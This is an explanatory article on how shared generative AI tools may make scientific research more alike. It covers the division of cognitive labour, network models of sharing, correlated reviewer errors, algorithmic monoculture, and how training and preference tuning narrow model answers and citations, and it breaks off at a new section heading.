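# How generative AI can make research more alike, and how to keep knowledge diverse

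## What is epistemic homogenisation, and where does AI enter research?

Epistemic homogenisation is a fall in epistemic diversity, the variety of questions, methods, viewpoints or standards of judgement within a community that produces knowledge, such as a scientific field. It has drawn fresh attention because researchers now use generative AI, software that produces text, images or data, at nearly every stage of their work, and many of them use the same few products.

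Suppose that a hundred teams study memory in teenagers, and each asks the same AI model what to investigate next. The answers differ but overlap, and forty teams (an invented number) end up with some version of a study on phone use before bed. The idea seems useful to each team, and no team sees the model's conversations with the others. A year later, the teams submit their papers to journals whose reviewers rely on the same model. Teenagers who sleep badly may reach for their phones, rather than the phones spoiling their sleep. If the model rarely flags this problem, all forty papers could get through review with the same flaw. Science needs replication, so forty studies of one question still have some value, but nobody decided that this question deserved so many.

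### Four kinds of likeness

People use the word "homogenisation" for at least four different things, and often present evidence of one as evidence of another.

Similar wording is the easiest kind of similarity to spot. If a hundred astronomers studying different stars all use one model to fix the English in their abstracts, the abstracts come back with the same adjectives and cadence. This mainly shows that the astronomers used the same tool, since their questions, instruments and conclusions have not changed. Strictly, it falls outside the definition above, because no question or method has been lost.

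The memory teams ended up with similar topics, meaning that many researchers were studying few questions. Researchers can share a topic and still use quite different methods. For example, one team interviews teenagers, another scans their brains, and a third gives them alarm clocks so that they can leave their phones in the kitchen.

Researchers can also use similar methods to study different topics. A historian of medicine, a political scientist and a marketing researcher may have no topic in common, yet all use the same model to label their documents as positive or negative. Any quirk in how that model handles sarcasm then affects the findings in all three fields.

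Similar judgements concern what counts as good work. Authors can send a journal a varied set of papers, but if every reviewer asks for a bigger sample and little else, papers for which sample size is irrelevant will fare badly. Judges can agree for good reason, as ten people checking a sum should. The danger is that they may also share mistakes, and adding more judges does not remove these correlated errors. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Idrissi (2026) describes an everyday example. When one model produces a promising argument, Idrissi asks two or three others to find what is wrong with it, then reads it critically as well. The objections often save time, but Idrissi does not treat the models' agreement as settling the matter, because their errors are not independent.

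*What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) distinguishes LLM homogenisation, a lack of variety in what the models produce, from knowledge collapse, the feared narrowing of what a whole society knows. Homogenisation leads to collapse only if enough people use the models and accept their output. For example, ten similar ideas from a model do not narrow research if the researcher who asked for them rejects them all.

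### What a large language model does

Most of the tools discussed here are large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained to predict text. They can write, summarise, analyse and judge. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. An LLM contains a huge set of adjustable numbers. Its developers set these by having the model repeatedly predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, and adjusting the numbers slightly after each error. They then train it further, for example on people's ratings of its answers.

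When someone types a question, the program computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, picks one, adds it to the answer and repeats. The choice usually involves chance, so two people who ask the same question tend to get different sentences, but both answers are drawn using the same probabilities. Similarly, if a hundred people roll copies of a die loaded towards six, they will get different numbers, but as a group they will roll more sixes than they would with fair dice.

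Besides LLMs, researchers use specialised AI models such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. These models can spread a method through a field just as well as LLMs can, but each does one job, whereas researchers can use an LLM at every stage from the first idea to the final review.

### Four roles for AI in research

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) warn about monocultures in which some methods and viewpoints crowd out the rest. As part of this warning, they sort scientists' published hopes for AI into four roles: Oracle, Surrogate, Quant and Arbiter. They capitalise the names to signal that these roles are visions and not inevitable.

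The Oracle works at the start of a project. It searches and digests a literature too large for anyone to read, and generates hypotheses from what it finds. A shared tool could affect the choice of topics most directly at this stage, and the first half of the memory example is already ordinary behaviour. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. When the scientists were exploring directions, they often asked the model to propose what to investigate. Once they had a specific research question, they typically supplied the idea themselves and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, also titled *Science at the Frontier*, 68% used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. All of these scientists had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers,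 so the figure describes users of the product, not scientists in general.

The Surrogate supplies data that would be slow or expensive to collect. In the social sciences, a model can answer questionnaires in place of human participants. In other fields, researchers have proposed generating medical images, nucleic-acid sequences or simulated cosmological structures. The main risk is losing viewpoints, because if one model replaces a thousand respondents, the study can include only the range of opinion that the model reproduces.

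In the Quant role, AI prepares and analyses data. Biologists already use it to annotate the functions of proteins and the types of cells, and social scientists discuss using it to code text and images, which used to take people a great deal of time. This clearly affects research methods, but it can be hard to see from inside a project that methods are becoming more alike. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026), a simulation study that builds on Messeri and Crockett, attributes this difficulty to the assumptions about theory and method that developers build into a tool through their design choices. Teams short of money or expertise may adopt the tool for its technical success without recognising those assumptions.

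The Arbiter is AI used to evaluate research. Proposals include software that screens manuscripts, writes peer reviews or predicts which findings other laboratories will reproduce. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) survey such systems in *Evolving Roles of LLMs in Scientific Innovation* and judge that they help with review and verification but remain weak at assessing novelty. This weakness matters because a field needs judges who can recognise unusual papers if it is to stay varied.

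Messeri and Crockett point out that Surrogates would produce datasets so large that researchers would need Quants to analyse them, and that the resulting papers would give Arbiters more to judge and Oracles more to summarise. So a field that uses AI at one stage has a reason to use it at the next.

None of the four is a writer, which now looks like an omission because Liao and colleagues found that reading and writing together made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. A later scheme from Zhang and colleagues has an Assistant that retrieves and synthesises, a Collaborator that generates hypotheses, a Scientist that runs a whole project, including the manuscript, and an Evaluator. They apply these labels to a particular set-up rather than the underlying model, since the same model can be an Assistant in one laboratory and part of a Scientist in another. By the same reasoning,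 one model can help to write a paper and later help to review it.

### How much researchers use AI

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom and analysed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini. Nearly half of the scientists said they used some form of AI every day. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that 46.6% of those surveyed used AI tools intensively, 30.6% frequently, 15.5% sometimes and 7.2% rarely or never. Hall notes that these shares may run high because the researchers recruited participants through online panels, where frequent AI users may be over-represented.

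The widely repeated figure of nearly seven hours saved a week comes from the same survey. According to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026), that average covers only the scientists who reported a net saving. They put most of the time back into research. Forty-one per cent of those surveyed said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, so ideas do not seem to be running short. However, Codreanu and colleagues also report "a tilt toward safer questions". This is the survey's closest finding to homogenisation, though it is self-reported, and safer questions could still differ from one another.

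Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) draws on about 207,000 research sessions. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that scientists used Claude most where it already performed well, not on the problems they called hardest. If scientists also chose their projects this way, research would drift towards whatever the tools do well. Session counts alone are not enough to tell whether they do.

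Research habits can change quickly. In mathematics, the share of new preprints (papers posted before peer review) that acknowledged AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, according to *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, Abrishami's analysis for the research group Epoch AI. In August, 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. For *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) went through 152 papers by hand, all from one week in September and in classical analysis and representation theory.

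| What the paper disclosed | Papers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI used for the mathematics itself | 53 | 34.9% |
| AI used only for language, typesetting or figures | 8 | 5.3% |
| No AI used | 6 | 3.9% |
| No statement | 85 | 55.9% |

De Bie thinks that the first row probably understates real use, which seems right given that 85 papers contain no disclosure. Part of the rise since April must also reflect a growing willingness to disclose. Some authors refuse to name the model they used, which makes homogenisation harder to assess. If a third of papers relied on AI, it would matter a great deal whether they all used one model or a dozen dissimilar ones, and these disclosures can't always show which.

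The number of papers has also grown. Monthly submissions to arXiv, the largest preprint server, doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then almost doubled again in two years, to 40,363. Writing for arXiv in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) names AI tools as one of the causes of the growth and announces a stopgap limit on how much each submitter may post. The limit took effect on 1 October, but submissions that month still reached a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). More papers are not necessarily more similar, but they require more reading and reviewing than people can comfortably manage, which is the problem scientists want Oracles and Arbiters to solve.

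### How to measure likeness

Nobody can read 40,000 papers a month to check how similar they are, so researchers usually use a model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, and no single number has a clear meaning. A simplified example uses only two, the first for how much a paper concerns sleep and the second for how much it concerns memory. Paper A is (4, 3), paper B is (3, 4), and paper C, which isn't about sleep, is (0, 5).

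Cosine similarity scores how closely two embeddings point the same way. Multiply the matching numbers, add the results, and divide by the product of the two lengths:

cosine similarity of A and B = (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 24 / 25 = 0.96

(The length of A is √(4² + 3²) = 5, and B and C have the same length.) A score of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles. A and C score 0.60, B and C score 0.80, and the average over the three pairs is about 0.79. If the third team instead writes a paper with the same embedding as A, the average rises to 0.97. Many researchers who report convergence mean a rise like this across thousands of papers.

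The score can miss differences in findings and methods. An abstract reporting that naps improve recall and one reporting that they do not will usually score as similar, although their conclusions are opposed. A method may take up half a sentence of an abstract, so a field could give up interviews and barely change the average. Similarity may also rise without any change in the research if everyone polishes their prose with the same model. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore defines epistemic diversity in a model as the expression of different valid knowledge, independent of phrasing. Diversity in this sense is a better thing to measure, but it is much harder to compute.

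Average similarity also doesn't show how papers are distributed across a field. If two papers sit at (5, 0) and two at (0, 5), their average similarity is 0.33. Four papers spread evenly between those same extremes average 0.60, so by this measure the field with two positions looks more diverse than the field with four.

### Conformity before AI

Scientists were becoming alike before language models arrived. They learn from the same textbooks, apply to the same funders and copy the methods that got their colleagues published. Zhang and colleagues describe a well-documented tension in which the number of publications has grown faster than the range of ideas they cover, while incentives favour conservative strategies over riskier exploration. Software also contributed to this before chatbots did. *What and Whose Knowledge?* compares present worries with older ones about recommender systems,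 the programs that choose what to show people online. The older worries were popularity bias, where already popular items are shown more, and filter bubbles, where people mostly see more of what they have already seen.

Research was already tending to become more alike, and AI could in principle reduce that tendency rather than add to it. The scientists whom Codreanu and colleagues surveyed also reported more insights from across fields, and a chemist who learns from a chatbot how geologists solve the same problem makes chemistry a little more varied. Anyone who finds that papers have grown more alike since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 therefore needs to compare them with the trend before that date, or with the work of researchers who did not use the tools, before attributing the change to AI.

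## Why does a research community need different approaches?

If papers are growing more alike, this could be because scientists have found out what works. Whether the change does harm depends on what a research community gains from variety, which philosophers, economists and mathematicians were debating long before generative AI. Most of their evidence comes from mathematical models and simulations, which are good for showing how variety could help but much weaker as evidence of how often it does.

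### Dividing the labour

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Kitcher (1990) imagines a community of chemists who all want to know the structure of an important molecule. Each chemist has a better chance of finding it with X-ray crystallography than by guessing with toy models. Because the chemists are rational, they all choose crystallography, and they still have not found the structure.

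Suppose that method A succeeds with probability 0.6 and method B with probability 0.3. Suppose also that half the staff is enough to give either method its full chance, and that the success of one has no bearing on the success of the other. If everybody works on A, the community solves the problem with probability 0.6. If half of them move to B, the community fails only when both methods fail:

chance of success after splitting = 1 − (0.4 × 0.7) = 0.72

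Scientists can all agree that method A is more promising than method B. Any scientist who asks a colleague or an AI model which is more promising should be told A. That advice is correct for each scientist, but if everyone follows it, nobody will work on B.

The size of the gain depends on the assumptions. To keep the algebra simple, Kitcher supposes that the two methods never both succeed, which would raise the chance of success from 0.72 to 0.9. If B works only on problems that A would have solved anyway, splitting adds nothing. The number of staff matters too. If half the staff gave A only a 0.45 chance and B a 0.2 chance, splitting would lower the overall chance to 0.56, and everyone should stay on A. In Kitcher's models, splitting becomes more attractive as the workforce grows, as the methods respond faster to extra people, and as their chances of success get closer.

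Scientists pursuing their own interests can divide themselves between methods A and B without a planner. Suppose ninety scientists are competing for a prize for solving the problem, and everyone who used the successful method is equally likely to win. If A has a 60% chance of success with sixty people and B has a 30% chance with thirty, each person's chance of winning is 1% (0.6 / 60 and 0.3 / 30), so nobody gains by switching. This works only if thirty people are enough to give B a proper trial. It also fails if all ninety start on A and one person alone would make no progress with B, because nobody has a reason to leave first. Kitcher suggests that a laboratory head could solve this by moving a whole group at once.

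Stubbornness can have the same effect. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could be large enough to move the continents. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for having them, even if their choice was unreasonable given the evidence at the time.

### How fast sharing can backfire

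Kitcher's chemists know the odds of success from the start, but researchers usually have to learn them by trying different approaches. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Zollman asks how much researchers should tell one another while they are learning.

In Zollman's example, four medical researchers can work on an old treatment that they understand well or a new one that is better, though none of them knows this. Their initial probabilities that the new treatment is better are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on the treatment they think is more likely to be better, so only the last two test the new one. Each of those two gets a mildly discouraging result, which has a 0.4 chance of occurring if the new treatment is better and a 0.6 chance if it is worse.

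The most optimistic researcher starts with a probability of 0.66, or odds of 1.94 to 1. One discouraging result multiplies those odds by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. That gives 1.29 to 1, a probability of about 0.56, which is still enough to justify another trial. Then the researcher hears about the colleague's discouraging result. The odds fall by another third, to 0.86 to 1, and the probability drops to 0.46. All four researchers now prefer the old treatment. They learn nothing about the new treatment from further work on the old one, so they never discover their mistake. The chance of two discouraging results is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so this outcome is not rare. If the optimist had not heard about the colleague's result, they would have run a second trial, and the group would have had a chance to correct its mistake.

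Zollman then simulated larger groups, with 10,000 runs for each arrangement. Each researcher saw the results of two neighbours in a ring, or of everyone in a complete network. The complete networks settled on an answer much faster, but the rings were right more often. In a ring, a run of unlucky results for the better option directly influences only nearby researchers, so someone elsewhere is probably still testing that option when its results improve. Zollman later called this transient diversity, which is variety that a community keeps while it searches and gives up once it has an answer.

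The history of stomach ulcers seems to show why a research community needs different approaches. In 1954, the gastroenterologist Palmer reported finding no bacteria living in the stomach after studying biopsies from more than 1,000 patients. Most researchers then dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, but Palmer had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the idea about three decades later and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005.

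The ring's advantage mostly disappeared when Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran the simulations with other settings (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017), so it would be rash to conclude that scientists should hide their results. Zollman had compared an option that works 50% of the time with one that works 50.1% of the time. With ten researchers and a better option that worked 51% of the time, the two networks' success rates differed by less than 2%, and at 52.5% they did not differ at all. The ring also had less of an advantage in larger groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network found the better option in 99.12% of runs and the ring in 100%, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network.

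For hard problems, Rosenstock and colleagues suggest better remedies than sharing less, such as having researchers keep testing both options, or requiring stronger evidence before anyone drops one. Both remedies let everyone see all the data. Every model they discussed needed some transient diversity, but the benefit of sharing less, which Zollman also found, depended on the model's settings.

Zollman (2025) also concludes, in the review *Beliefs and Social Networks*, that diversity helps with difficult problems and does little for easy ones. One kind of difficult problem is a "rugged landscape", in which many mediocre solutions have only worse ones nearby, so small improvements lead to a dead end. (Researchers have since simulated shared AI advice on such landscapes.) In several laboratory experiments, groups did better on such problems when each person saw less of what the others had found.

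Copying can also narrow a search too early. In simulations in *Better than Best*, groups whose members adopted any solution better than their own could outperform groups whose members always adopted the best one available. A tool that recommends the best-known method to everyone would encourage the second habit.

### Do diverse teams beat able ones?

Splitting the staff between A and B is a hedge, since only one method has to work. Hong and Page made a bolder claim in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), that a team picked at random from a pool of capable problem solvers can beat a team of the best individuals in that pool. In *Making the Difference*, Page attributes the benefit to combining tools, which can achieve more together than separately.

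Hong and Page's simulation puts 2,000 points in a circle and gives each a random value. The aim is to find the highest value. Each problem solver is a list of three different step lengths between 1 and 20. The solver (4, 12, 13) checks the value 4 points ahead and moves there if it is higher. It then tries 12 points ahead, then 13, and repeats the list until all three steps fail. In a team, another member takes over from that spot. Of the 6,840 possible solvers, a team of ten picked at random did better than a team of the ten that did best alone. Hong and Page argue that the best solvers in a large pool resemble one another, so they tend to get stuck in the same places.

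Hong and Page also published a theorem that is false as stated, though Page later described it as being as certain as 1 + 1 = 2. The mathematician Thompson showed in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem fails because it does not rule out ties between points. Ruling them out makes it true but trivial, because it assumes that no solver always succeeds alone, that all of them together always do, and that extra copies of a solver add nothing.

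Thompson illustrates this with six solvers and a die that picks one of them on each roll. A team picked by fifty rolls will almost certainly include all six solvers. If you instead roll 10,000 times and keep the best fifty picks, you will almost certainly get fifty copies of the single best solver. The first team beats the second, but an employer choosing among job applicants can't learn anything from this, since people are not identical copies of each other.

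Thompson also reproduced the simulation and got the same result, but attributes it to randomness rather than diversity. Hong and Page had scored diversity by comparing two lists position by position. Thompson built teams with the highest possible diversity score, and they did worse than the median random team.

This second objection is weaker than the first, because the score is a poor measure of variety. It rates (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different, although they contain the same three steps. Thompson lists the ten best solvers from one run and a sample random team. The ten best use only 10 of the 20 step lengths between them, while the random team uses 19. At least in that run, the random team was far more varied, which could well be why such teams get stuck less often.

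Even so, a simulation with random values around a circle is a strange model of research. In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) replicated Hong and Page's models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models cannot reliably show whether or when it does. The type of task seems to matter a great deal. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarises earlier research in which diversity mattered more than individual ability when groups estimated a quantity, while ability tended to matter more for hard technical or mathematical problems.

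### When judges share their mistakes

Reviewing is closer to estimating a quantity, and we can study it with simple arithmetic instead of simulations. Suppose that *n* reviewers each give a paper a score equal to its true merit plus an error. Each reviewer's error has variance 1, meaning that its average squared size is 1. Any two reviewers' errors have correlation *r*, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical.

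The error of the average score is the sum of the errors divided by *n*. Squaring that sum gives *n* terms that average 1 and *n*(*n* − 1) cross-terms that average *r*, so:

variance of the average = [*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*² = *r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*

Adding reviewers shrinks the second part towards zero but does not change the first part, *r*. Dividing 1 by this variance gives the number of independent reviewers who would do equally well.

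| Correlation between errors | 3 judges are worth | 10 judges are worth | Upper limit, however many judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 | 10 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.26 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.88 | 2.70 | 3.33 |
| 0.6 | 1.36 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a correlation of 0.6, the average of a thousand judges is less accurate than the average of two independent ones. The table leaves out any fixed bias that all the judges share. If every reviewer marks interview studies down by one point, the average score for those studies is one point too low.

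A less accurate judge can therefore be the better addition to a panel. Suppose an editor has one reviewer, whose error variance is 1, and wants a second. Adding an equally accurate reviewer whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 with the first's lowers the error variance of their average score to 0.8. Adding a reviewer with twice the error variance but independent errors lowers it to 0.75.

People's errors correlate too. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point to shared culture and overlapping information as causes, and give the example of hiring managers who tend to overrate physically attractive candidates. Whether three AI reviews are worse than three human ones therefore depends on how accurate each reviewer is and on which group shares more of its mistakes.

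### How a better tool can lead to worse decisions

Shared mistakes also matter when nobody averages anything. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In its main model, two firms hire one person each from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's own ranking.

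Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions, using a more accurate algorithm can leave both firms worse off. However accurate the firms' own rankings are, there is a somewhat more accurate algorithm that each firm does better to use, whatever the other firm does. But the two people hired would be better on average if both firms used their own rankings instead. This resembles Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow every driver down.

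The harm falls on the second hire. The firm that goes first gets a better candidate by using the algorithm, but the other firm has to take the algorithm's runner-up. If the algorithm ranks an excellent candidate near the bottom, both firms miss that person. A firm that makes its own ranking adds information. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee that needs to hire two people. It can take the top two from one ranking, or it can hire the first and meet again the next day to rank the rest afresh. One of their two conditions implies that the second meeting is worth holding. Two funders who rank proposals with the same AI model would face a similar problem, because both would pass over any good proposal that the model undervalued.

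The losses in their numerical examples are small. In one, the total quality of the hires falls by about 4%, and in another, with three firms, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. They can construct much worse cases, but also cases in which sharing an algorithm makes no difference or helps. An algorithm that is accurate enough is worth sharing despite the correlation. They also warn that such losses could be hard to notice, since they can persist at a low level without a sudden failure.

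Later work is more reassuring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there. Raghavan has also returned to the subject with Hedden, and they conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than critics have supposed. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms with separate algorithms hired better people than firms that shared one equally accurate algorithm, but a shared algorithm that averaged all the separate estimates did best. Somebody would first have to produce those estimates, and Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether this would be practical.

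They also expect competition to limit the damage, because a firm can profit by finding good candidates everyone else's algorithm overlooked. This should reassure employers more than scientists, since a firm benefits from the good candidates it hires, whereas an anonymous peer reviewer gains very little by spotting a paper that the shared model underrated.

For Hedden and Raghavan, perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture is that a single algorithm may explore too little. It tends to favour familiar types of candidate over new ones, whose quality is less certain. If nobody hires the new types, nobody finds out how good they are. Similarly, once Zollman's four researchers stopped testing the new treatment, they could no longer learn how well it worked.

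### What diversity costs

Most of the effort that goes into a second approach produces nothing new. If the community with methods A and B splits its staff evenly between them on each of 100 separate problems, the people using B will solve an average of 30, but those using A will also solve 18 of these. Half the staff therefore adds only 12 solutions. The split is a mistake if those people could have done something more useful elsewhere.

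Diversity also delays agreement. In the simulations with 100 researchers, the ring took about a hundred times as many rounds to agree as the complete network, and was less than one percentage point more accurate. In medicine, some patients would get the worse treatment throughout that time. Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that mechanisms that create diversity can do harm when they keep a community from settling quickly on a successful theory. Researchers who are both stubborn and poorly informed about each other's results may never agree. Some of these mechanisms are also likely to split a community into opposing camps, according to Zollman's 2025 review.

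Diversity has almost no benefit to offset these drawbacks when a question is easy, but it may be worth maintaining for a while when the question is hard. Transient diversity at least ends when the community finds its answer. Methodological pluralism, the view that some subjects need several methods that cannot be reduced to one, has no such end point, so a community that accepts it has to keep supporting all of those methods.

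## How do AI tools come to favour some kinds of knowledge?

A researcher who relies on an AI tool will hear about a less popular approach only if it turns up in the tool's answers. Several steps make that less likely, from what people write down to the AI-written text that later models learn from. Researchers have directly measured how tuning narrows a model's answers, which papers models cite, and how alike different companies' models are. Claims about other steps rest mostly on reasoning, and nobody has followed the whole chain from a model's training text to the topics a field studies.

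### What the training text contains

LLMs learn from text that people have written, digitised and made available in bulk. A technician who can hear that a centrifuge is about to fail may never have described the sound in writing. Farmers may pass on what they know about local soils by word of mouth, in a language with few websites. Experiments that find no effect often go unpublished because journals prefer positive results. LLMs will therefore capture little of this knowledge, but the size of the gap is a guess because nobody can measure how much was never written down.

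Where written records exist, researchers can measure the imbalance. *Biases in Scholarly Recommender Systems* (2023) could be a starting point, since it notes that the Science Citation Index leaves out most non-English journals.

The models' answers show a similar bias. For topics tied to eight countries, *What and Whose Knowledge?* compared claims in models' English answers with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The answers reflected the English articles significantly more for five countries, and the local-language ones significantly more for none. The researchers asked their questions in English, so the gap might be smaller for questions in the local language.

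Models also seem to favour papers that are free to read. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that between 77% and 92% of the genuine references produced by ten models were open access, compared with about 50 to 55% of published literature. This may be because the text of open-access papers is easier to obtain for training. Models may also favour well-known papers, which may be more likely to have a free copy online.

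Rare knowledge can also be lost by chance. Suppose one article in 10,000 describes an unusual method, and a model learns from 1,000 articles picked at random. The chance that none of them describes the method is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) uses similar reasoning to show that a limited sample cuts off the rare end of a distribution, called its tail.

### From likely text to typical answers

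A base model is one that has only learned to predict text. Developers then tune it, usually by training it on example answers and then on preferences. In the preference stage, people or other models compare two answers, and the developers adjust the model towards the preferred one. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes evidence that raters tend to choose the answer to which the base model already gave a higher probability, even when both are equally correct.

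A little algebra shows what this taste for the familiar can do. Preference tuning typically rewards high-scoring answers and penalises the model for moving far from the base model. The best compromise multiplies each answer's old probability *p* by e^(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. If all the answers are equally good and raters simply like familiar ones, the score might be α × ln *p*, where α is the strength of that liking. Then:

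new probability ∝ *p* × e^(α ln *p* / β) = *p*^(1 + α/β)

Each probability is now raised to a power greater than 1, which makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer. The table shows the effect on four equally good explanations of why teenagers sleep badly, using invented starting probabilities.

| Explanation | Base model | Mild sharpening (power 2) | Strong sharpening (power 4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
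| Phones | 50% | 72% | 93% |
| Early school starts | 25% | 18% | 5.8% |
| Anxiety | 15% | 7% | 0.8% |
| Noisy housing | 10% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Effective number of answers | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

The effective number is e^(−Σ *p* ln *p*), which would be 4 if the four answers were equally common. If a hundred teams each asked the base model for one explanation, about ten would be given noisy housing. After strong sharpening, the chance that at least one team would get that explanation is 14%.

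Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, measured a change of this kind in book reviews. They compared human reviews of 742 books with reviews by several models, and scored how positive each book's reviews were on average. The share of books in the most positive band was 2.8% when people wrote the reviews, 5.9% when the base version of Llama 2 did, and 82.1% when the preference-tuned version did. They use the term "generative monoculture" for this narrowing relative to the human text that a model learned from. It can be useful. The models' solutions to programming problems used a smaller range of algorithms than people's did, but were more than twice as likely to be correct.

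Preference tuning isn't always the main cause of lost variety. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tracked Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released its intermediate versions. Across 15 tasks, the effective number of different answers in a batch of 16 fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. One version lost 62% of its variety in meaning while learning from examples written by two other models, and another 4% in preference tuning. A version that learned from more varied examples lost 38% while learning from them and another 23% in preference tuning.

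Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on one set of programming tasks and 83% on a test of following instructions. In story writing, one version of the model produced stories that were far more varied in wording but more alike in meaning, so a search for repeated phrases would have missed the change.

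Researchers can occasionally find the source of a pattern in a model's output. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's stock story about a character called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its tuning data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models' output is more varied than the text it is supposed to match, so narrowing isn't inevitable.

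### What disappeared from answers about climate change

An average diversity score doesn't show which ideas are missing. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) tried to find out by asking 29 models for the best or most promising solution to climate change. They worded the request in 64 ways, repeated each wording 50 times, and sorted the solutions into 48 topics. They also compared base and tuned versions of models from eight open model families.

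Tuned models mentioned renewable energy much more often. The odds of a mention were about 45 times higher in the large tuned models than in the smaller base models. If a base model mentioned renewables in 20% of its answers, odds 45 times higher would give about 92%, or 4.6 times as often. Social and political approaches, alternative economic systems and nuclear energy all became rarer after tuning. But nuclear energy appeared much more often in the low-cost versions of leading commercial models, so different developers' choices can push a topic in opposite directions.

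A smaller test on poverty and homelessness produced a similar pattern. Tuned models more often mentioned retraining workers and universal basic income, and less often mentioned reforms affecting landlords.

These results show a loss of diversity, but not whether that loss is harmful. The prompts asked for a "concrete" solution in a single sentence, which leaves little room for a second idea and may favour technology over politics. The base models' answers are also not a survey of human opinion. If renewables are the best single answer, naming them every time is good advice, just as Kitcher's chemists would have been right to call crystallography the better method. Anyone who wants to know what else to try needs to ask a different question or use a model that gives more than one answer unprompted.

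### Which papers models cite

Students who ask a model for ten papers to read are likely to get famous ones. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, the references that exist had a median of 359 to 1,132 citations, depending on the model, while field medians were between 50 and 100. This comparison may exaggerate the models' bias, because people's reference lists also favour famous papers. For example, if nine papers in a field have 10 citations each and a tenth has 910, the median paper has 10 citations, but 91% of all citations go to the tenth.

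Comparing models with people is fairer when both supply citations for the same passage. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) hid the citations in more than 63,000 passages from language-processing papers and had six LLMs write replacements. The models cited popular and older papers more often than the human authors did. The difference was greatest in passages that contrasted one piece of work with another, where people more often cited recent, niche papers. The models were also less critical of the work they cited.

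However, the models reached further beyond an author's circle of collaborators. This offers some support for Ghafouri's (2025) argument in *A Theory of Information, Variation, and Artificial Intelligence* that AI can make knowledge within each field more uniform while making it easier to combine ideas from different fields. The support is weak because socially distant authors may still work on the same subject.

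Other studies also find that models prefer highly cited work, but their results differ on whether models favour older or newer papers. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) describes an earlier study in which ChatGPT favoured older papers, while *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) describes large experiments in which models favoured more recent ones. *Who Gets Cited?* also reports that biases by gender and country were weaker in models' suggestions than in people's citations, so using a model could make some reading lists fairer.

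None of this proves that a high citation count causes a model to recommend a paper. Models may recommend famous papers because those papers are more relevant, an objection that *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) raises against earlier correlational studies. Researchers also relied on citation counts before chatbots, because most academic search engines use them to rank results.

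### Why different companies' models agree

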